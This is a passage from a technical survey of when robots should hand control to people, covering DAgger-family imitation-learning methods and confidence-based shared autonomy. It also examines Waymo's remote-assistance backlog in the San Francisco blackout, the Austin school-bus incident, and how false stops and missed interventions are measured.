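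### Yielding when no known goal fits

A robot can help a person reach a goal only if that goal is in its model. Suppose a robot arm's model includes two places to put a cup, but the person steering it wants to pour the contents into the sink. The arm may pull the cup towards one of those places while the person fights it. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) developed a method called Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy, in which the robot yields control to the person when no goal in its model explains the person's input.

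Ordinary probabilities can hide this situation because they compare the known goals only with one another. If the person's movements would have a probability of 0.001 when heading to place A and 0.00001 when heading to place B, A is 100 times as likely as B, so the robot becomes 99% sure of A even though neither place explains the movements well. When Zurek and colleagues tested a robot arm on a path to an unknown goal, blending control according to such probabilities soon left the user with none.

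Their method rates each goal separately. It uses the model confidence *β*, which Fisac and colleagues used to predict where people would walk:

*β* = *tk* / [2(*λ* + extra cost)]

Here *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of controls and *λ* is a constant. The extra cost measures how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal. The robot picks the most likely goal and sets its share of control to

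*c* = 1 − 1/*β*, or 0 if *β* is below 1

For an arm with seven controls after ten time steps, ignoring *λ*, *β* is 7 if the person's path has an extra cost of 5, and the robot gets 86% of the control. If the extra cost is 50, *β* is 0.7 and the person keeps full control. When *β* is low for every known goal, the robot can also ask for demonstrations and learn the new goal.

Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm with the new method, with no assistance, and with a common form of blending in which the robot's share of control grows as the arm nears the predicted goal. When the robot knew the goal, both kinds of assistance worked about equally well, and the new method required fewer key presses and produced smaller errors than no assistance.

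When the goal was new, or the task was to pour from a cup, the common method steered people towards the wrong place. The new method led to significantly less effort and error than the common one, and performed much like no assistance, as intended. After five demonstrations of each task, the new method reduced effort on both, but it did not improve accuracy or smoothness for the simple new goal.

On the unfamiliar tasks, people rated every method poorly for understanding and usefulness, including the one that stayed out of their way, until the robot had learned from their demonstrations. That method also has trouble with very unsteady input, which can look like an attempt at an unknown task. A person with a severe tremor might therefore lose the robot's help when it would be most useful.

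Even when the goal is clear, a command may be ambiguous because a joystick has two directions, while an assistive arm may have seven joints. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) used adaptive conformal prediction to put a calibrated range around the joint movements a user probably intended. If the range is too wide, the robot can stop or ask what the user meant. The method detected uncertain commands but could not distinguish uncertainty caused by users' different preferences from uncertainty caused by imprecise movements in the training data.

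*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) applies confidence-based sharing to navigation. The robot mostly leaves the steering to the user in open space, and helps more when it is about to hit something or reach the goal it has predicted. Participants in the user study noticed that the robot sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of runs went unfinished as a result. Some experts who could already steer smoothly saw little difference between the methods.

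### One threshold or two

Takeovers avoid the problem of averaging the person's commands with the robot's, because only one of them steers at a time. They matter most in interactive imitation learning, where the person's actions also become training data. A robot that uses policy steering checks whether asking the person a question would be enough before it hands over control.

Many of these methods descend from DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it reaches, and engineers add those examples to its training data. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the robot act only when the disagreement among its networks is below a limit and its proposed action is close to the expert's. They call the first condition the doubt rule. The same doubt limit applies whether the robot gives up control or takes it back.

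The second condition is a problem for human experts. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert in EnsembleDAgger provides an action at every time step. A program can do this easily, but a person would have to keep steering even while the robot was in control.

The doubt rule was more useful. With a simulated running robot, it produced better training than the closeness rule for the same loss of performance along the way. In a separate test with a pendulum, the closeness rule let the robot act wherever its action matched the expert's, sometimes in dangerous positions. The doubt rule relies on the assumption that familiar situations are safe because experts avoid danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have "bottleneck" states, where even an expert must pass close to failure. When a robot moves a fork towards someone's mouth, for example, a small error could hurt the person,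 even though the robot may have seen the movement hundreds of times.

A single limit also causes rapid switching when the signal hovers around it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with separate limits for entering and leaving human control. It builds on SafeDAgger, which predicts whether the robot's action will differ too much from the person's and uses that prediction to switch control in both directions. LazyDAgger uses the prediction only to hand control to the person. While the person is steering, the robot compares its proposed action with the person's actual one and takes back control only when the difference is below a stricter limit.

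The table simplifies this by applying both designs to the same invented doubt signal. Both hand over control when doubt rises above 0.50. The first takes it back when doubt falls below 0.50, while the second waits until doubt falls below 0.30.

| Doubt | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Person | Robot | Robot |
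| Two limits | Robot | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Robot |

Control changes hands eight times with one limit and twice with two. The person steers for four steps in the first case and eight in the second, so two limits reduce the burden only if switching itself is costly. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

*B* = *LC* + *D*

where *C* is the number of switches, *D* is the number of human actions and *L* is the time a switch takes, measured in actions. The burden is 8*L* + 4 with one limit and 2*L* + 8 with two. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 44 and 18. One limit is better only if a switch takes less than two-thirds of an action.

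The researchers tested both methods on a physical robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. In ten trials each, SafeDAgger succeeded twice and LazyDAgger eight times. SafeDAgger switched control between the robot and the person 53 times and used 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger switched 21 times and used 43. SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had finished the difficult part, and five of its eight failures occurred because it ran out of the 15 actions allowed. LazyDAgger's advantage partly reflects more human help, since people performed almost half of all actions with LazyDAgger and about a quarter with SafeDAgger.

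LazyDAgger's second limit doesn't prevent missed interventions, because it uses the same rule as SafeDAgger for when to call someone. In both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's, the robot should have asked for help and didn't. In some simulated tasks, LazyDAgger's longer takeovers were worthwhile only if switching was slow. With a four-legged robot, LazyDAgger reduced the total burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

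### Calling a person within a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* combines its novelty trigger with a risk trigger, which can catch the bottleneck states that a doubt limit misses. It estimates the chance of success and gives less weight to successes further in the future, so a robot that is stuck or progressing slowly also appears at risk. In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a cylinder, the robot would call for help if the ring were wedged against the cylinder's side, even if it had encountered that position many times before.

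The supervisor sets a budget, and the software uses it to choose the limits. With a budget of 1%, it places each limit so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. The software gives control back to the robot only when the estimated risk is below the median and the difference between the person's action and the robot's is below average. The gap between the two sets of limits makes takeovers longer and less frequent, as in LazyDAgger.

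The novelty and risk triggers each have their own 1% budget, so the total can be almost twice that. In the ring task, novelty caused a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, or 1.94% together. A supervisor who can respond in only 1% of steps would need to set a lower budget for each trigger.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 48 for LazyDAgger. Without either the novelty trigger or the risk trigger, it succeeded in 49. Better timing may not explain the whole gain, because ThriftyDAgger also gave the robot more corrections to learn from. It used about 44 human actions per successful training attempt, while HG-DAgger used about 20.

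In the ten-person study, each participant supervised three robots doing this task. They played the memory-card game only while no robot was calling, and with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots and did not play at all. The table gives averages per person over 350 time steps:

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
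| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next-best method, and people found 58% more pairs in their card game. People did better than with HG-DAgger even though they were no longer watching the robots. The researchers suggest that people using HG-DAgger struggled to monitor three robots at once. Robots also waited less time for an operator, an average of 26 time steps compared with 37 for LazyDAgger. These results come from one simulated task and a fleet of three, so they are limited evidence about larger fleets or operators doing more important work.

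### Learning when a person would step in

Novelty and estimated risk are indirect signs that a person would want to intervene. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, published in June 2025, describes AIM, a method that learns a score for this directly. A high score *Q*(*s*, *a*) means an expert would probably step in if the robot took action *a* in situation *s*.

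For the first two journeys, an expert watches and intervenes at will. AIM then trains the score on the situations in which the expert acted. It compares the expert's action *a*ₕ with the action *a*ᵣ that the robot would now take:

*J*_AIM = E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) + 1)²] + E[*f* × (*Q*(*s*, *a*ᵣ) − 1)²]

The first term pulls the score of the expert's action towards −1. The second pulls the score of the robot's action towards +1, but only if the two actions differ by more than a set amount (*f* = 1). If the expert brakes at a junction where the robot would accelerate, the score for braking moves towards −1 and the score for accelerating moves towards +1. Once the robot has learned to brake there, *f* becomes 0 and its action gets a low score, so it stops asking for help at that junction, whereas the members of an ensemble may still produce different braking levels.

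A second part of the loss spreads the scores back in time:

*J*_TD = E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))²]

Here *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′, and *γ* is 0.99. If the highest score in the next situation is 1, this pulls the current score towards 0.99, so the robot can call for help some steps before the likely mistake. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

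The robot hands over control when its current situation scores above the 95th percentile of the situations it has already been in. It takes control back when its action is close enough to the expert's. Because the threshold is a percentile, 5% of the stored situations always score above it. The robot therefore hands over less often only when its new situations score lower than its old ones.

The paper illustrates the problem with ensemble uncertainty using two moments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the first, the robot car was a novice and needed intervention when the car in front suddenly turned right, but the ensemble's uncertainty stayed below its threshold. In the second, the robot car had become skilled enough to take a curve safely, but the uncertainty rose above the threshold and triggered an unnecessary request. The threshold was the same both times, and moving it to correct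 one error would have made the other worse. AIM's score matched the expert's judgement in both cases.

The researchers then limited each method to 2,000 steps of an expert's time, and tested the trained cars on new roads without help:

| Method | Journeys completed | Steps driven by the expert | Share of all training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 24% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 21% |
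| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 45% |

The expert itself completed 84%. HG-DAgger's expert drove for fewer steps because the time spent watching also counted towards the limit.

The paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. That figure matches the rise in completed journeys from 58% to 82%, with nearly the same amount of expert driving. It does not mean 40% fewer takeovers, since the expert's share of driving was lower with AIM during the first 4,000 steps but slightly higher over the whole of training. In a second simulation, where the robot navigated a series of rooms, AIM needed much less expert help. It reached a 63% success rate with 400 expert steps, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger with 2,000.

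Most of AIM's advantage in driving appears to come from looking ahead. Without the second part of the loss, the car completed only 57% of journeys, about the same as with ThriftyDAgger.

No people took part in these comparisons. The expert was a neural network. During the first journeys it intervened whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a fixed amount, so AIM learned to reproduce that rule, which is simpler and more consistent than human judgement. *ThriftyDAgger* had already criticised such rules, because a large difference between actions can be harmless when a gripper is moving through open space, while a small one can ruin a grasp. A human expert might step in late or out of impatience, and AIM would learn those habits too.

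According to *Reward-DAgger* (2026), engineers have to retrain or recalibrate learned triggers as the robot's skills change. Its method calls a person based on task progress over two time scales, which a general-purpose model estimates. In simulation, the robot's success rate without help improved in all three rounds of training, and the method gave the highest return on human effort of those compared. ConformalDAgger instead adapts by widening its range after a surprising correction.

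### Blending compared with switching

Blending is usually smoother than switching. If a robot is moving at half a metre a second and the operator's joystick is at rest, a sudden handover commands the robot to stop immediately. Changing *c* gradually gives the operator time to match the robot's speed. But blending is not always smooth, as the rapid swings in the peg experiment showed, and software can make a switch less abrupt by limiting the robot's acceleration.

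A takeover makes it clearer than blending does who is in charge. When control is blended, an operator who pushes right while the robot steers left with 60% of the control will see the robot drift left, and may not know whether to push harder or assume a fault. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes that users usually cannot see the robot's estimate of their goal. It describes two displays that could help. One draws a box around the object the robot predicts the person wants, and the other shows every candidate with a confidence score. The spring in the peg experiment gave the operator similar information by touch, which leaves the operator's eyes free but conveys only how confident the robot is, not what it has got wrong.

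For some tasks, the choice may make little practical difference. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) tested both approaches with people who steered a simulated telepresence robot by joystick. Outcomes were similar whether people pressed a button to take over from the robot or the robot combined their input with its own. In navigation, an operator can often correct a poor course a moment later, so the result may not apply to inserting a peg or cutting tissue.

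Takeovers usually produce cleaner training data than blending, because they record what the person chose to do, while blending may record an action that nobody chose. If the robot pushes 10 millimetres left and the person pushes 10 millimetres right with equal shares, the arm stays where it is, and a robot trained on that example would learn to stand still. Recording only the person's command does not fully solve this, because an operator who aims 60 millimetres to the side to overcome the robot's half of the control would teach the robot to miss the hole by 30 millimetres.

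*BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's actions with the robot's during corrections, but tries to limit the robot's influence on the recorded correction. It sets the shares separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can correct the height of a gripper while the robot keeps it level. The person gets more control when their action points in a different direction from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when they push hard. In a direct conflict, the recorded action should therefore be mostly the person's own.

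The timing of takeovers can make their data less useful for training. Some methods treat the actions just before a takeover as mistakes that the robot should learn to avoid. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that this becomes unreliable when people step in late. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes two seconds to respond, 20 actions separate the error from the takeover. A method that penalizes the last ten would discourage harmless movements and leave the real mistake uncorrected. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) raises a related problem for robots that call for help themselves. A trigger that detects failures well may still hand over at a poor moment for learning, so the person spends much of their effort on steps the robot could already do.

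## The people who answer: limited numbers, delay and mistakes

A question or a takeover helps a robot only if someone is free to respond, responds in time and makes the right decision. Much of the public evidence comes from inquiries into robotaxi companies, particularly Waymo. Its remote staff fell behind during a blackout in San Francisco, and one of them gave a car in Austin a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

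On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

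Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the company noticed no particular trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

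Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Some later accounts wrongly reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis.

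A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so refusing new passengers did not quickly clear the streets.

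Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city also recorded a Waymo car in the way of firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. But SFMTA acknowledges that its staff did not keep these records to study robotaxis, and that the effects of stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

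### When many robots become unsure at once

Each car that asked about a dark signal may have been acting sensibly. A wrong decision at a junction can cause a crash, and an agent usually answers within seconds. A designer who considered one car at a time would therefore see little harm in asking and set a strict threshold. During the blackout, that threshold led many cars to send questions to the same staff.

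Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing an answer in any minute. If the requests are independent, agents receive about eight a minute and rarely more than 16. If a blackout raises the chance to 25% for every car, they receive about 200 a minute. Better calibration would not prevent this surge, because each car's estimate of its own chance of error could already be accurate.

The penalty for asking therefore depends on how many other robots are asking. A long queue could raise it so much that asking is never the best response, as could happen in the earlier example with four responses. A fleet could raise the penalty automatically as its queue grows, so that cars with mild doubts slow down and carry on while agents deal with the harder cases. But this works only if the cars have a safe alternative to asking, because a car that waits in a junction for an answer has in effect halted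 there.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer the car at the back of a line first, it still cannot move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays. He also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane because it has no answer should count as level 4, the level of automation at which a vehicle needs no human to fall back on.

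Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the cars' uncertainty about dark traffic signals. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that managers can act sooner. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

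Fewer checks should reduce false stops but could also increase missed interventions. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars usually handled dark signals well. Judging the new threshold also requires knowing how often an agent told a car not to cross, but neither of Waymo's accounts includes that number. The remedy also covers only blackouts. An earthquake or a flood could lower confidence across a whole fleet for reasons that a blackout marker would not explain.

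Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the blackout as evidence that regulators need rules for remote assistance, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

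City supervisors were also unconvinced. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a March hearing at which Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo had also created a system to rank problems by urgency. A state law requires companies, by 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. KQED later reported that a supervisor had asked Waymo about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July.

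### How many questions the staff can answer

The public cannot tell how close most fleets are to running out of human help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people assist their vehicles, and all seven withheld the figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies" for the company's driverless trucks. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 6% of its remote interactions, down from about 90% in 2022, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

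Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. If each request takes an assumed 20 seconds, one agent can answer 180 an hour and 70 agents can answer 12,600, or 4.2 per vehicle. If vehicles average more requests than that, a queue builds up.

The fleet has since expanded. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. The table applies the same 20 seconds to each size:

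| Fleet | Requests per vehicle per hour that 70 agents could answer | Agents needed to answer 4.2 per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.2 | 70 |
| 4,000 | 3.15 | about 93 |
| 20,000 | 0.63 | about 467 |

Waymo may not need to hire at this pace, since it told Markey that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. It also said that a car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, so many may take up little of an agent's time. But the 70 agents include specialists who deal with collisions and emergency crews, and a request can go only to someone certified for that type of task, so the usable capacity for one kind of question could be far below 4.2.

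If vehicles have to wait for an answer, exceeding the limit makes them stand still for a large share of the time. With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, each vehicle can receive one answer every 14.3 minutes on average. If it needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving, it will stand still for the other 4.3 minutes of each cycle.

A low average does not prevent delays when requests arrive together. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked one question at the same moment, and 70 agents had done nothing but answer them, the last car would have waited almost four minutes. The agents would have answered 420 cars within two minutes, and the other 409 would have passed the point at which California counts a stoppage.

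By the same arithmetic, 70 agents could have handled all 7,000 crossings in San Francisco in 33 minutes, even if every crossing had required a 20-second answer. This suggests that the total number of questions was not the main problem. The backlog is easier to explain if the requests were bunched together, took much longer than usual or needed agents with a particular certification. The calculation assumes that Waymo had as many agents in December as in February, and it leaves out requests about anything other than dark signals.

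A company can also limit the number of vehicles that might need help. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet early costs the company fares, but it keeps vehicles in the depot, where they cannot block a junction. It serves the same purpose as the early suspension that Koopman recommended.

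### Delay compared with the time a robot has left

The companies told Markey more about latency, the time that data takes to travel between a vehicle and an agent. The figures below are one-way and in milliseconds:

| Company | Latency | Location of agents | Can agents drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
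| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | No |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the greater latency adds risk. The extra delay matters little when a stationary car asks a question, because an overseas agent adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip, and Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The office's report also notes that companies set their own latency limits, because no federal standard or research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

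Delay matters more when a person steers. Markey's report cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous. With that delay in each direction, a car at 10 mph travels 2.7 metres between an event and the moment the operator's command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. Tesla lets remote operators take control only as a last resort and only at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

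In a takeover, the person's own delay is usually longer than the network's. The operator has to notice the request, study the scene, work out where the robot is heading, choose an action and move the controls. A moving robot has to compare this delay with the time left before it must begin to stop:

time left = (distance to the hazard − stopping distance) / speed

Suppose the delivery robot is 3 metres from the edge of a road. At its full speed of 1.4 metres a second, it needs 1.19 metres to stop, so an operator has 1.3 seconds to take over. At half speed, it needs 0.47 metres to stop, and the operator has 3.6 seconds. If operators typically need 5 seconds, neither speed leaves enough time, and the robot should stop on the pavement before handing over. With 5 metres of clear pavement, the operator would have 6.5 seconds at half speed, and the robot could keep moving.

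Any queue adds to the operator's delay. If the expected wait for a free operator is 30 seconds, the robot should stop in all of these cases. The right response therefore depends on the staff's workload as well as the robot's confidence.

Remote assistance avoids much of this problem because the vehicle usually slows or stops before it requests help. Motional's cars typically do so while stationary or moving very slowly. If nobody responds, Aurora's trucks perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. These designs protect the vehicle when an answer is late, but it may still stop where it is a hazard to others, as in San Francisco.

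### When the person is wrong

A quick answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

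The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of these events. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

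All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither explanation fits the known facts well. Waymo's licence exception applies to its agents in the Philippines, and its usual latency from US centres is about 150 milliseconds. The bus was also standing still with its signals on, so slightly outdated images would probably have shown much the same scene.

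The assurance may be sound when an agent suggests a path but weak when the agent supplies a fact. If a cyclist enters the suggested path, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as one of Waymo's videos shows. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car had asked for because it was unsure. A car has much less basis for rejecting an answer when its own sensors have not settled the question.

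It can still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose a car is 90% confident that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer this type of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "no", Bayes' rule gives

*P*(active | "no") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The signals still have a 32% chance of being active, so the car should stay stopped and ask someone else. If a second agent independently says "no", the chance falls to 2.4%. Under *CATWAY*'s losses, a robot may proceed when the chance of danger is below 5.3%, but a designer would have good reason to require more certainty beside a school bus. A second opinion also takes another agent's time, so a company would want to keep it for questions where an error could injure someone.

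Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behavior around school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that fix was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Reuters does not attribute these incidents to remote advice. So while the Austin case shows that an agent's mistake can cause a violation, it does not show how often this happens.

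Companies try to prevent such mistakes through training, rest and supervision. Waymo retrains its agents every six months. If an agent makes an error, it immediately withdraws their certification until they complete further training. May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo measures whether its agents answer correctly and how long they take. A company that puts too much weight on speed could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly, especially when a queue is growing.

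### How false alarms change the response

If a robot keeps calling for help when it doesn't need any, its operator learns that the next call is probably needless too. The operator may then finish other work first, approve the robot's plan after a glance or ignore the call. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. False stops can therefore lead an operator to miss a later intervention, even when the robot asks for help at the right moment.

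A stricter threshold can contribute to this. In the earlier example with 100 kerbs, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut missed interventions from six to one, but the share of stops at which the robot actually needed a person also fell, from 44% to 23%.

Suppose the operator examines every request carefully at the lower threshold but, at the higher one, gets used to needless requests and wrongly tells the robot to proceed in three of the nine cases where it needs help. The robot then gets four kerbs wrong instead of six, so the higher threshold prevents two errors, not the five the designer expected. If the operator makes this mistake in five of the nine cases, the higher threshold prevents no errors, even though the operator has more than four times as many requests to answer.

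Waymo's cars request advice even in some situations where they could proceed confidently, and they resolve most requests before an agent answers. By the definition used here, many of these requests are false stops, though each may delay the car by only a few seconds. Waymo treats them as a useful extra check, but they are less useful if they lead agents to think their answers rarely matter. The NTSB has not established why the agent in Austin answered wrongly, so that case is not evidence of the cry-wolf effect.

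Companies could reduce false alarms by letting robots miss more of the times they need help, but if a robot often fails to call, its operator has to keep watching it, which defeats the purpose of robot gating. Companies can instead cancel requests that a robot has already resolved, and mix in recorded scenes with known answers to check whether operators are still looking carefully.

### Novices step in earlier

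Operators also differ in how long they let a robot struggle. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* with 27 people who watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck, for example in a narrow passage or at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

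Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare their timing directly. They measured it against the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators, who intervened closer to that moment. Novices responded to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling or returning to a place it had already visited. The others knew more about how such robots behave and gave the robot longer to recover.

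Their patience could prevent false stops when a robot can free itself, but the robot got stuck in every tunnel, so this experiment cannot measure that benefit. Stepping in early could have saved time. The limit of one intervention may also have made some people wait. The comparison is tentative because only five operators were experienced. The statistical test also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. The tunnel also affected timing more than expertise did.

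The finding still matters for robots that learn from people's interventions. A method such as AIM would learn to ask for help earlier when trained on novices' interventions than on those of experienced operators. A company that changed its staff could therefore unintentionally change the robot's threshold for asking.

Showing operators the robot's confidence might help them judge when to wait, but only if they use it. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Conlon and colleagues in which robots gave people predictions of how well the robots would perform a task. The predictions caused problems with trust and performance when the robots did not account for the operator's experience, particularly among novices, who ignored the stated confidence.

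## How often robots stop needlessly and how often they fail to stop

A designer has to count both false stops and missed interventions to weigh one against the other. The table applies four common measures to the earlier example of 100 kerbs, where the robot could cross 90 alone and needed a person at the other 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-stop rate | False stops ÷ cases the robot could handle alone | 5/90 = 5.6% | 30/90 = 33.3% |
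| Missed-intervention rate | Missed interventions ÷ cases that needed a person | 6/10 = 60% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Intervention rate | All stops ÷ all cases | 9/100 = 9% | 39/100 = 39% |
| Accuracy on the cases the robot keeps | Correct actions ÷ cases where it carries on | 85/91 = 93.4% | 60/61 = 98.4% |

The intervention rate alone does not show whether a robot stopped in the right places. Suppose two robots each stop at nine of the 100 kerbs. The first stops at nine of the ten hard kerbs. The second stops at nine easy kerbs and drives on at all ten hard ones. Both have an intervention rate of 9%, but the missed-intervention rate is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

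*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* applied a confidence threshold of 0.39 to predictions of what a person in a kitchen video would do next. For one clip, two ways of combining the model's answers each left a single action above the threshold, so a robot using either method would have acted without asking. One method correctly predicted "close fridge", while the other wrongly predicted "remove food".

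Accuracy on only the cases the robot handles itself can be misleading too. A robot that crosses one easy kerb correctly and halts at the other 99 has an accuracy of 100%.

A published false-alarm rate also depends on what the number of needless stops is divided by. At the 0.5 threshold, the robot stopped needlessly at 5.6% of the kerbs it could cross, but 56% of its stops were needless. Comparing robots is harder still because studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues describe safety evaluation for robot arms as fragmented, as some tests check plans before any movement and others measure failure detection, recovery or the quality of contact.

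### When hazards are rare

Most moments in a robot's working day are safe, so even a good detector can produce mostly false stops. Suppose a robot checks its surroundings 100,000 times and 1 moment in 1,000 is hazardous. If its detector catches 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 5% of the safe moments, the robot will stop for 95 of the 100 hazards and stop needlessly 4,995 times.

| | Hazard (100 moments) | No hazard (99,900 moments) |
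|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | 95 | 4,995 |
| Robot carries on | 5 | 94,905 |

The robot stops 5,090 times, and only 95 of those stops, or 1.9%, are justified. There are about 53 false stops for every justified one. In general, if *h* is the share of moments that are hazardous, *d* the share of hazards the detector catches and *f* its false-stop rate, then

share of stops that are justified = *hd* / [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

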